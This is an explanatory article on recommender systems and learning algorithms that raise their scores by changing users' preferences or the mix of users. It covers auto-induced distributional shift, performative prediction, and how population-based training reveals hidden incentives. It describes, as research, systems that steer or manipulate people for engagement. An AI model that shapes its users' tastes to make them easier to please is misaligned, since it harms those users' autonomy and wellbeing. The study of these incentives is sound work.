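# Learning systems that make users more predictable or easier to satisfy

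## Two ways for a recommender to raise its score

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items, such as films, news stories or products, each person sees from a catalogue too large to look through. Its developers judge it by a score, such as the share of items that people click, the time they spend watching, or how accurately the system predicts their next click. One way to raise the score is to get better at working out what people like and showing it to them. The other is to change the people, or the mix of people who stay, so that they are easier to predict or please. A chatbot that learns from its users' approval can raise its score in the same two ways.

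Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the second possibility for general readers in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and claimed that social media feeds already work this way. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) supplied most of the terms for discussing it and ran early experiments on which training methods lead a learner to raise its score this way.

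### The feedback loop

The second route exists because a recommender works in a loop. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) formalize this loop in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. At each moment, the user has preferences that nobody observes directly. The system shows a slate (a short list of items), and the user picks an item, with probabilities that depend on those preferences. The system records the slate and the choice, then uses its records to compose the next slate. Meanwhile, the user's internal state changes, partly because of the items shown.

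"Preferences", "tastes" and "interests" here all mean the hidden state of a user that determines how likely they are to choose each item. Under this broad definition, a user's preferences change if they start clicking on jazz because a first recording taught them that they enjoy it, and also if their liking for jazz grows through repetition alone.

Netflix's homepage is a current example of the loop. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that composes the whole page. Each training example combines the data the system had about a user, the page it showed, and the user's response, such as playing a title, giving it a thumbs-up or abandoning it. The engineers first train the model on pages that drew a good response, then update it every day with the latest day's data and a sample of older data. They warn that once the model's own pages enter the training data, repeated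 training on the output of earlier versions may degrade it.

The argument depends on the last step of the loop, in which exposure changes the user. Psychologists have long found such changes outside recommenders. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that after choosing between two options, people often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. This makes it plausible that a feed changes its users too, but does not show by how much. As Carroll and colleagues observe, a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still look successful by the usual scores, as long as the user stayed engaged.

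### Policies, rewards and horizons

The standard terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook defines them. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; for a recommender, it is the rule by which the system chooses what to show a user, given what it has observed so far. A *reward* is a number that arrives after each action, say 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The learner tries to maximise the expected value of

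G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after that, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, the tenth reward in line carries about 39 per cent of the weight of the first. With γ at 0 only the first counts, and the textbook calls such a learner *myopic*. Myopic training, then, optimises the current step's reward alone, and long-horizon training optimises the sum of rewards over many steps.

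Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017), in *Unknowable Manipulators*, described a social network's feed in these terms, with the user's estimated mental state as part of the situation and engagement as the reward. They worried that a feed might discover weaknesses in people, much as a game-playing program had learned to win an Atari boxing game by trapping its opponent in a corner. They argued by analogy and ran no experiment, but they identified the ingredient that matters, which is a learner that gets credit for what happens later.

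Many recommenders are instead based on supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict labels (clicked, not clicked) from examples. Supervised learning theory usually assumes that the examples are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d., meaning that each is a fresh draw from one fixed distribution, whatever the model predicted before. If that were true, the second route would not exist, because nothing the system showed today could affect who turns up tomorrow or what they want. Krueger and colleagues observe that developers often keep this assumption for systems that plainly violate it.

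### A two-topic example

In this invented example, a recommender's best choice depends on how far ahead it optimizes. A user clicks on topic A with probability 0.5 and on topic B with probability 0.4. Showing B once raises the probability for B to 0.9, where it stays. Showing A changes neither probability.

| Rounds | Expected clicks, always A | Expected clicks, always B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
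| 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 8.5 |

The last figure for B is the sum of 0.4 for the first round and 0.9 for each of the next nine. Showing B yields 0.1 fewer expected clicks than showing A in the first round, but B's total is higher by the second. A myopic learner that knows the current probabilities never shows B. It compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows A, which leaves the user unchanged, so it faces the same comparison in the next round.

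For a learner with an unlimited horizon the answer depends on γ. A steady reward of 1 per round has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), so always showing A is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), and always showing B is worth 0.4 + 0.9γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by (1 − γ), B wins when

0.4(1 − γ) + 0.9γ > 0.5,

which simplifies to γ > 0.2. That is a low bar. At 0.2, a click in the next round counts for only a fifth of a click now, while the textbook's worked examples tend to use 0.9.

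In general, if A has probability *a*, and B starts at *b* and rises to *c*, showing B is worthwhile when γ exceeds (*a* − *b*)/(*c* − *b*), which is the clicks given up now divided by the size of the change in the user. If one showing lifted B only to 0.55, γ would have to exceed two thirds. If it lifted B to less than 0.5, no discount factor would make B worthwhile. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system that can hardly influence people will probably have no incentive to change them, while one that can easily influence them often will. It adds that a longer horizon gives a system more room to change people, since no recommender can addict anyone in a single step.

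In this example, the change makes the user both easier to please and easier to predict. A system that always predicts a click is right half the time when the probability of a click is 0.5, and nine times in ten when it is 0.9. A user can also become easier to predict but harder to please. If the showing had put the user off B and lowered the probability to 0.1, a system scored on clicks would have done worse, while one scored on accuracy for B would have gained just as much as before. So the choice of score affects which changes raise it. For engagement, the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives two reasons why some tastes raise the score more than others: the catalogue may hold more content for them, or a strong taste may produce more engagement than a lukewarm one.

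Some deployed systems fall between myopic and long-horizon optimization. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) at Pinterest write their ideal objective as a discounted sum of rewards, each equal to 1 if the user comes back or stays active within a set period. Such returns are rare, late and hard to trace to any one recommendation, so in practice the team credits each recommended image with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the same session, giving later events less weight. According to *GenRec* (2026), Netflix's ranking model uses an ordinary ranking loss that gives more weight to the kinds of engagement that reward models rate as valuable in the long term, which requires fewer resources than full reinforcement learning.

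The name "reinforcement learning" is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead a system optimizes. A model that optimizes only one step ahead can still account for later consequences if its developers include them in the label for that step. If an image changed what a user wanted for the rest of the session, Pinterest's reward for showing it would include the effect of that change.

### Shifts that a learner causes in its own data

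A distributional shift is any change over time in the distribution of data. Krueger and colleagues single out *auto-induced distributional shift*, which is a change in a learner's input data caused by its own predictions or actions. If a crash predictor is trained only on summer data, its input data undergoes a distributional shift when snow first falls, but the shift is not auto-induced because the predictor did not cause the snow.

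Such shifts come in two kinds. If *x* is the user and *y* is what the user clicks, a *covariate shift* changes P(*x*), who the users are, while a *concept shift* changes P(*y* | *x*), what a given user wants.

For covariate shift, Krueger and colleagues give the example of a media outlet that publishes inflammatory stories, which attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away. If the remaining readers are easier to predict, the system's predictions become more accurate even though it has learned nothing new about anyone. For concept shift, they cite experiments in which seeing a fake news story made people rate it as more accurate. A system that shows such stories would presumably raise interest in them. The two-topic example is also a concept shift.

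A recommender can raise its score by losing some users, even when nobody's tastes change. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two categories of content, in which each user keeps receiving items until they dislike one. Items in the first category have a 0.95 probability of being liked by one type of user and a 0.1 probability of being liked by the other. For the second category, the probabilities are 0.79 and 0.81. The second category has the higher average, 0.8 against 0.525, so the myopic policy, which considers only the next item, always shows it. That yields about 4 liked items per user, while always showing the first category yields 9.55. Nine in ten of the users the first category does not suit leave at once, but the users it does suit stay long enough to more than make up for the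 loss. The paper also proves that the gap between the myopic policy and the best one can be arbitrarily large.

An auto-induced shift is not always harmful. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If the warning works, the driver brakes and avoids the crash, which makes the prediction false and changes the system's data, as intended. They compare this with a medical case. In one hospital dataset, asthmatic patients with pneumonia had a lower predicted risk because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. A hospital that relaxed their treatment because of this prediction would also cause a shift, but a harmful one.

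Changes of taste are harder to judge than collisions, because the person judging the change is also the person who has changed. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that some users welcome the changes a recommender causes. One of these two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them. The arithmetic of topics A and B doesn't show whether the user is better or worse off at 0.9.

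### Incentives that are present, hidden, revealed or pursued

Krueger and colleagues use "incentive" to mean a relation between a behaviour and a score, rather than a motive, and they distinguish several states an incentive can be in.

- An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the learner's score.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if that learner would come to show the behaviour, more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training.
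- It is *hidden* if the learner would not, even then.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually does the thing.

A familiar example of a hidden incentive is the incentive to memorise test answers. A trained model would score better on its developers' tests if it had memorised the answers, but the developers hide this incentive by keeping the test data out of training.

In the two-topic example, the incentive to show B for the sake of later clicks exists whichever learner is used. It is hidden when γ is 0 and revealed when γ is 0.9. Even then, a learner may not pursue it, because a learner that has never tried B has no data showing that B leads to later clicks. Carroll and colleagues (in the 2023 paper) list limited data, too little training, low capacity and getting stuck in a local optimum as reasons a system might fail to act on an incentive it has.

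This matters for anyone trying to infer safety from good behaviour. A recommender may leave its users' tastes alone because its training hides the incentive to change them, or because the incentive is revealed but the recommender is not yet good enough to act on it. In the second case, more data or a larger model could change its behaviour even if the training method stayed the same. The first case looks more stable, but it depends on details of training that developers may alter for unrelated reasons. Krueger and colleagues found that adding an outer loop, a process that selects among learners by their results, could be enough to reveal the hidden incentive.

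### By-products and trained effects

A recommender can also change people in ways that don't affect its score. Suppose that each time the recommender shows A, the user also loses some interest in topic C, which it would never have shown anyway. Because this change doesn't affect the score, no training method could have led the recommender to cause it for the sake of reward, so it is a pure by-product.

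The case is less obvious if the myopic learner sometimes tries topics at random, as many recommenders do. One trial of B raises the user's click rate on B to 0.9. From then on the learner compares 0.9 with 0.5 and keeps showing B. It ends up where the long-horizon learner does and benefits from the change in the user, but it found that change by chance, whereas the long-horizon learner gave up clicks to get it. The myopic learner's training gave the first showing of B no credit for the clicks that came later.

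One way to tell the two learners apart is to imagine that recommendations no longer influence the user, so B stays at 0.4 however often it appears. The long-horizon learner, retrained from scratch under those conditions, goes back to A, while the myopic learner makes the same first choice as before and tries B at random just as often. Carroll and colleagues mention a related proposal, which counts a system as an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change how it acts.

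The distinction also limits what a developer gains by hiding or removing an incentive. This removes the pressure towards a change, but the change may still happen incidentally. Krueger and colleagues think this is often the right result, since a system with a positive incentive to *preserve* preferences would resist even changes that come from good arguments or evidence. But incidental change can also do harm, and the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues notes that even myopic recommenders can influence users in systematically undesirable ways. Ashton and Franklin observe that when a recommender keeps learning from its own users, it is hard to know whether the system has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether the system has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. For example, any of the three could explain a log in which clicks on B rise from 0.4 to 0.9.

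## The mathematics of learning and steering

Performative prediction, a young branch of learning theory, separates the part of a system's score that comes from learning about users from the part that comes from changing them. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a navigation app sends so many drivers down a quiet road that the road jams. Recommendations tend to work like the bank's forecast, because a video that the system predicts people will watch gets a prominent place on the page, and so more people watch it.

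### Risk on data that the model has changed

Let θ (theta) stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss, or error, on one example z, which consists of a user's features x and an outcome y. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution of ordinary supervised learning with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of examples that arises once model θ is in use. The map can describe a covariate shift, a concept shift or both. A model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

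PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

The *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model is the best predictor for the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The two can differ because a stable model only has to outperform other models on its own data, and deploying those models would have produced different data. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a developer can check stability with data from a single model, by retraining on the data and checking whether the model stays the same. To confirm an optimum, the developer would have to know how every other model performs on the data its own deployment would produce.

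The basic framework has no memory. A given model always produces the same distribution, whatever came before it, so people return to their old behaviour as soon as the old model does. This limits the framework's use for studying tastes, because it rules out a lasting change like the one in the two-topic example. But the framework can express how a score depends on a population that responds to the model, which is enough to show where the second route to a better score comes from.

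### Two terms in the risk

In a survey that is also called *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) split the performative risk in two. Write Risk(θ, D) for the expected loss of model θ on distribution D, and suppose that model φ (phi) is currently in use. For any new model θ,

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term, the *learning* term, is the loss the new model would have if people kept behaving as they do under the current one. A developer can estimate it from existing logs. The term in brackets, the *steering* term, is the change in the new model's loss when the model is held fixed and the population moves from D(φ) to D(θ). If it is negative, the new model has made people easier for it to predict. A developer can't measure the steering term from the old model's logs, because D(θ) doesn't exist until the new model is deployed.

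As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, the equation is a tautology, because it adds and subtracts the same quantity. It also doesn't show how anyone chose θ. A developer who thinks only about the first term still gets the second, which may help or hurt. How much a firm could gain from the second term depends on how far the firm can move its users, which the survey calls performative power.

### The biased coin

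Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stability and optimality with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The feature x is either 1 or −1, and the outcome y is 1 with probability

P(y = 1 | x) = 1/2 + μx + εθx.

Here μ (mu) is how far the feature alone shifts the probability that y = 1, and ε (epsilon) is how strongly the prediction shifts it further. The model predicts 1/2 + θx, and its loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. One could read x = 1 as a user who already leans towards a topic and y = 1 as a click. The higher the predicted chance that this user will click, the more the system promotes the topic.

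It is enough to follow x = 1, since x = −1 is its mirror image. Call the true probability p = 1/2 + μ + εθ and the prediction q = 1/2 + θ. The expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first part is the coin's randomness, which no forecast can remove while p is fixed. The second is miscalibration, the penalty for predicting a probability other than p.

To find the stable model, hold the data fixed at whatever some deployed model θ′ has produced. Then p is a constant, and the best response is to set q equal to it, which means θ = μ + εθ′. A stable model is its own best response, so θ = μ + εθ, and therefore

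θ = μ/(1 − ε).

To find the optimal model, let p move along with θ. Substituting both expressions into the error and collecting terms gives

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest where its slope, −2μ + 2(1 − 2ε)θ, equals zero:

θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the risk as 1/4 − μ²/(1 − ε)² for the stable model and 1/4 − μ²/(1 − 2ε) for the optimal one. The table below sets both μ and ε to 0.2. Its first row is the model a developer would get by fitting the coin before any forecast had influenced it, when p was 0.7.

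| Model | θ | Prediction for x = 1 | True probability | Randomness | Miscalibration | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated, but the optimal model has lower risk even though it predicts 0.833 when the true probability is 0.767. This exaggeration adds 0.0044 to its risk through miscalibration, but it also pushes the coin further from 50–50, which lowers the risk from randomness by 0.0086. In terms of learning and steering, if the stable model is the current one, switching to the optimal model raises risk by 0.0069 on the existing data and lowers it by 0.0111 by moving the coin.

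Steering does not always make a model's predictions more accurate. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes a travel-time forecast in which predicting a fast trip attracts traffic and slows the road. The travel times in this example contain no randomness, so the stable model predicts every trip exactly and is therefore also the optimal model.

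In the coin example, miscalibration limits the steering because the same prediction both influences people and is scored. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues study what happens when an institution uses separate predictions for these two roles, as when a bank publishes one credit model and decides by another. They prove that this can lower the institution's risk below the ordinary optimum. With the coin, the institution could announce θ = 1, which raises p to 0.9, and privately predict 0.9. Its risk would be 0.09, less than half of the optimal model's. A recommender can similarly separate steering from prediction if it can promote an item without also forecasting more clicks on it.

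### When repeated retraining settles

Developers usually deal with shifting data by retraining. In the idealised version, called *repeated risk minimisation*, they deploy a model, collect the resulting data, fit the best model to those data alone, and repeat with the new model. For the coin, each round replaces θ with μ + εθ. Starting from θ = 0, the rounds give 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, and each closes four fifths of the remaining distance to 0.25.

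Perdomo and colleagues prove that the same happens in general if three quantities are in the right proportion.

- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how strongly people respond. If the parameters move by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one has to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
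- *Smoothness*, β, limits how strongly the loss responds to the data. If an example moves by d, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most βd.
- *Strong convexity*, γ, is a minimum curvature of the loss, which makes the best model for any given data sharply defined. (It has nothing to do with the discount factor, which shares its letter.)

Retraining converges to a unique stable model if ε < γ/β. Suppose two developers deploy models a distance d apart. Their data then differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most βεd. Because the losses have curvature of at least γ, the two best-fitting models are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, the two developers' models get closer with every round, wherever they started, and converge to the same point. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so ρ = ε.

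The condition is tight, meaning that retraining can fail if any part of it is not met. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is certain to be 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and certain to be 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. Jumps like this are common in practice because people act on thresholds. For example, a school might offer extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Even when stable models exist, finding one can be intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once ρ passes 1, the problem becomes as hard as computing Nash equilibria in general games, even if the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly.

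A further difficulty is that recommenders record responses only to the items they show. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) find that when outcomes are visible only for the people a model accepts, retraining on those outcomes alone can undermine the guarantee of convergence.

### How far stable models are from optimal ones

Perdomo and colleagues also limit the distance between a stable model and an optimal one. If moving an example by d changes the loss by at most L·d, then

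|θ_optimal − θ_stable| ≤ 2Lε/γ.

So the two are close together when the influence on the data is weak or the loss is sharply curved. For the coin, with θ between 0 and 1, L is 2 and the bound is 0.4, while the true distance is 0.083.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that L is often so large that the bound is uninformative, and that a stable model can be the worst model available. In the paper's construction, deploying θ makes every data point equal to εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², so the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.7 and θ between −1 and 1, the risk is −0.2θ², which is lowest at the two ends and highest at 0. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.7 each round. A developer who started at the optimum, θ = 1, would therefore move from a risk of −0.2 to about −0.1 after one round and on towards 0, even though every round would reduce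 the loss on the data then available. The convergence condition holds throughout, since 0.7 is less than 1, but it guarantees only that retraining converges to a stable model, which here is the one with the highest risk.

### Stability without assumptions about people

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, February 2026) drops the conditions on how people respond. It covers online algorithms, which update a model after each new example. An algorithm's *regret* after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the single fixed model that would have done best on the same examples. Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round approaches zero. Many standard methods achieve this, including gradient descent with suitable step sizes. The paper proves that any deterministic algorithm with sublinear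 regret reaches stability for any distribution map, including maps with jumps, as long as the loss is bounded.

The mixture of all the models the algorithm has deployed, θ₁ to θ_T, becomes stable. For each prediction, the mixture uses one of these models, drawn at random with equal probability. In expectation, no single model would beat the mixture by more than Regret(T)/T on the data the mixture produces. This margin shrinks roughly like log(T)/T for strongly convex losses and like 1/√T for losses that are merely convex. The theorem does not imply that the parameters converge or that the most recent model is stable on its own. Neither can be guaranteed in general, because some problems have no stable model.

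In the threshold example, if the developer retrains on all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest batch, the models stop jumping between 0 and 1 and converge to 1/2, which is also the optimum. In September, Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduced the required number of deployments to roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision. They also showed that when ρ is at most 1, the developer can average the mixture's parameters into one model that is itself stable.

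The February paper's most useful extension for recommenders covers data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, such as the listening habits of someone who has followed a music service's playlists for years. Here too, the algorithm produces a sequence of models that no fixed model would have beaten on average on the data that actually arrived.

Regret compares the deployed models with a rival on the examples that the deployed models brought about. It leaves out the examples that the rival would have brought about, which is where any gain from steering would lie. Models with low regret can therefore still have a very high performative risk, and Farina and Perdomo say that stable solutions can maximise this risk in the worst case.

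### What retraining leaves out and live comparison includes

The slope of the coin's performative risk has a part for learning and a part for steering:

[2θ − 2(μ + εθ)] − 2εθ.

The bracket is the slope on current data, with the coin held fixed. Retraining uses only this part and stops where it is zero. The remaining part, −2εθ, reflects the coin's response. At the stable model it equals −0.1, so a slightly more confident forecast would lower the risk, but the current data don't show this. In the terms of the previous section, the incentive to steer is present at θ = 0.25 and retraining hides it. Miller and colleagues make the same distinction from the developer's perspective. Reaching the optimum requires anticipating the population's response, and to "myopically retrain" leads only to stability.

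A developer can still get the steering gain without anticipating anything, by trying models out. Suppose the stable model is live and an engineer proposes θ = 0.30.

| Comparison | Risk at θ = 0.25 | Risk at θ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models scored on logs from θ = 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.1900 |
| Each model scored on the data it produces | 0.1875 | 0.1840 |

The new model fails the offline test but passes the live test. The engineer sees a lower error in the live test and ships the model. Nobody involved needs to intend any influence on users, or even know that there is any. If the team repeats this often enough, with small steps in either direction, it ends up at 0.333. A real test would detect more or less of the steering gain depending on its design, because each version needs its own users for long enough that their response shows up in the measurements.

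Researchers have turned this kind of comparison into algorithms for reducing error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review methods that deploy slightly different models, measure each one's risk on the data that follow, and move in the direction that lowers it. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) takes a similar approach. It computes the learning part from current data and estimates the effect of the population's response from differences between nearby deployments, without modeling how people behave. Such local searches are guaranteed to find the optimum only if the performative risk is convex (bowl-shaped). Miller and colleagues show that, under an extra condition on the distribution map, convexity is guaranteed only up to ε = γ/(2β), half the level at which retraining stops being certain to converge. Above that level, a search may have to try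 very different models.

Retraining can also acquire the steering gain indirectly, through *regularisation*, which adds a term to the loss that usually penalises large parameters. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) shows that regularisation can correct the mismatch between the point where retraining stops and the optimum. For the coin, adding δθ² to the loss moves the stable model to μ/(1 + δ − ε). Setting δ to −ε gives confident forecasts a small bonus and puts the stable model exactly at the optimum. Retraining still uses only current data, but choosing δ by looking at live results builds the coin's response into the loss. Choosing among whole learners by their results can do the same.

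### How far people move without any steering incentive

Retraining still changes people's behavior, though purely as a by-product. The coin's probability was 0.70 before any forecast influenced it, and it is 0.75 under the stable model and 0.767 under the optimal one. By the time retraining stops, it has therefore produced three quarters of the shift that the optimal model would.

With stronger feedback the by-product can be much larger. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies a forecast of how long people will watch a video. Actual watch time is s + b × (forecast), where s is the part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the effect of the video's quality. The forecast affects watch time because the platform promotes videos with high forecasts. Retraining gives the same recursion as the coin, in which the new forecast is s + b × (old forecast), and for b between 0 and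 1 it settles at s/(1 − b). If s is one minute and b is 0.9, the forecasts run 1, 1.9, 2.71 and approach 10 minutes. At 10 minutes the model is perfectly accurate, and people watch for ten times as long as they would have without its influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) also concludes that one can always find accurate predictions of social events, however the predictions affect them, but that these predictions are often undesirable.

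Hardt's own reading is more hopeful. If b is the same for every video, retraining multiplies every value of s by the same factor, which preserves their order. With enough regularisation, this holds even when b is above 1 and the values would grow without limit under plain retraining. A platform whose clicks were 90 per cent due to its ranking and 10 per cent due to quality would still end up ranking by quality.

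But retraining preserves the order only if b is the same for every video, and Hardt also works out the case where b varies. Suppose one video has s = 1 and b = 0.5, and another has s = 0.8 but responds more to promotion, with b = 0.8. Retraining takes the first to 2 and the second to 4. The video that people would have watched less without the platform's influence ends up ranked first, and the forecasts for both are exactly right.

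## Training setups that hide or reveal the incentive

Krueger and colleagues tested myopic training, a seemingly simple way to keep the incentive hidden, and found that it can fail even when the score and the learner stay the same. They had raised this possibility in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

Two "unit tests", named after software checks on one small piece of code, each give a learner a way to improve its later scores by making its current score worse. The learner passes if it doesn't make this trade. The tests are deliberately so easy that a lack of data or capacity can't explain a pass, so a pass is good evidence that the training hides the incentive.

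### Population-based training

Most of the failures involve population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). Developers use it to tune *hyperparameters*, which are settings that ordinary training leaves fixed, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters). Many learners train side by side, each in its own copy of the environment. This training is the inner loop. After every T steps of it, where T is called the *interval*, an outer loop does three things:

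1. It scores every learner.
2. It overwrites the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, including both their parameters and their hyperparameters.
3. It nudges the hyperparameters of all the learners at random.

Training then resumes until the next interval ends. With ten learners and an interval of five steps, the outer loop overwrites two learners at the end of each interval.

Population-based training gives the outer loop more control than most tuning methods do. A developer who tries several learning rates and keeps the best one affects what the learner does only through that setting. Population-based training also copies the learner's parameters, so when one learner happens on a behavior that scores well, its copies inherit that behavior in full. This can happen many times within one training run. "Population Based Training of Neural Networks" (2017) reported that copying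 parameters alone helped somewhat, that copying both parameters and hyperparameters worked best, and that 20 to 40 learners were enough for strong and consistent gains.

In the unit tests, Krueger and colleagues had the outer loop score each learner only on the last step of the interval, so they did not ask for good long-run results at either level.

### A prediction test

In each round of the supervised test, the learner receives no input and predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂. Its loss is the squared error. Both numbers are random with mean 0, so the best prediction for the current round is 0 for each. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is normally σ², but y₁ is exactly 0 if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for y₂ in the previous round.

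A learner that always predicts 0 for both y₁ and y₂ has an average total squared error of σ² + 1. If it instead predicts slightly above 0.5 for y₂, it adds about 0.25 to its loss on y₂ but eliminates its loss on y₁, for a total of about 1.25. The incentive therefore exists whenever σ² is above 0.25. With σ² = 1, the less accurate forecast of y₂ cuts the average total loss from 2 to about 1.25.

Nothing leads plain gradient descent to a prediction of 0.5 for y₂. The slope of the expected loss with respect to that prediction is twice the prediction, so gradient descent always pushes it back towards 0. The slope doesn't contain σ², because this round's prediction doesn't affect this round's variance. Moving part of the way to 0.5 wouldn't help either, since the benefit starts only at the threshold.

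A learner can still cross the threshold by accident because its target is noisy. If each update moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the latest y₂, the prediction varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.23 and exceeds 0.5 about 1.5 per cent of the time. That rises to about 19 per cent if each update moves it halfway.

Only an outer loop can preserve these accidents. A learner whose prediction was above 0.5 just before the scoring step has a lower expected loss on that step, so the outer loop is more likely to copy it. Krueger and colleagues found that plain learners almost never failed the test, while large populations under population-based training often did.

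### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The reinforcement learning test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Here a single learner plays against its own previous action, which it can't observe.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
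|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Compared with cooperating, defecting always adds 1/2 to the current round's reward and subtracts 1 from the next round's. A learner that always defects gets −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating once is worthwhile if the discount factor γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so a learner that trains as intended should defect, and cooperation counts as failure. Cooperating corresponds to showing topic B in the two-topic example.

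The learner has one parameter, which sets its probability of defecting. It trains with REINFORCE, a method that makes each action more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed. This might favour cooperation after all, because a learner that has just cooperated gets better rewards, which reinforce whatever it is doing. Joe Carlsmith raises this worry about a similar game in the report *Scheming AIs* but doesn't settle it.

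In this test the worry can be settled by calculation. Let p be the probability of cooperating. REINFORCE moves the parameter by the reward times p after a defection, and by the reward times −(1 − p) after a cooperation. If the previous action was to cooperate, the expected move is

(1 − p) · (1/2) · p + p · 0 = p(1 − p)/2.

If it was to defect, the expected move is

(1 − p) · (−1/2) · p + p · (−1) · (−(1 − p)) = p(1 − p)/2.

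The two are equal, and both favour defecting. Cooperating earlier adds 1 to the reward for either action, so it reinforces whichever action comes next, and on average these effects cancel. Plain REINFORCE did learn to defect.

Adding population-based training changed the outcome. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, and the learners cooperated more when the population was large and the interval between outer-loop steps was short. Their explanation is that a short interval lets the outer loop act more often, while a large population is more likely to contain a learner that does unusually well over the long run, which the outer loop then copies.

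### How an outer loop brings the incentive back

One obvious explanation is that the outer loop works on a longer time scale. Over an interval of T rounds, a learner that always cooperates gives up 1/2 in every round and gains 1 in every round after the first. It therefore finishes T/2 − 1 ahead of a learner that always defects, or 4 ahead when T is 10.

But population-based training also produced cooperation when T was 1, where the outer loop does not work over a longer time scale than the inner loop. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a learner's current action and its situation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, so it probably starts the round in the better row of the table. If it cooperates with probability p, its average reward is (p − 1)/2, which rises with p. Defecting earns more when the inner loop compares two actions by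 the same learner, but the outer loop compares different learners, and those that cooperate more tend to earn more.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how this can sustain cooperation. Five learners all cooperate, with no inner loop and an outer loop that replaces the worst learner after every round. Then learner 1 starts defecting. Krueger and colleagues describe the first two rounds, and the rest follow from the same rules.

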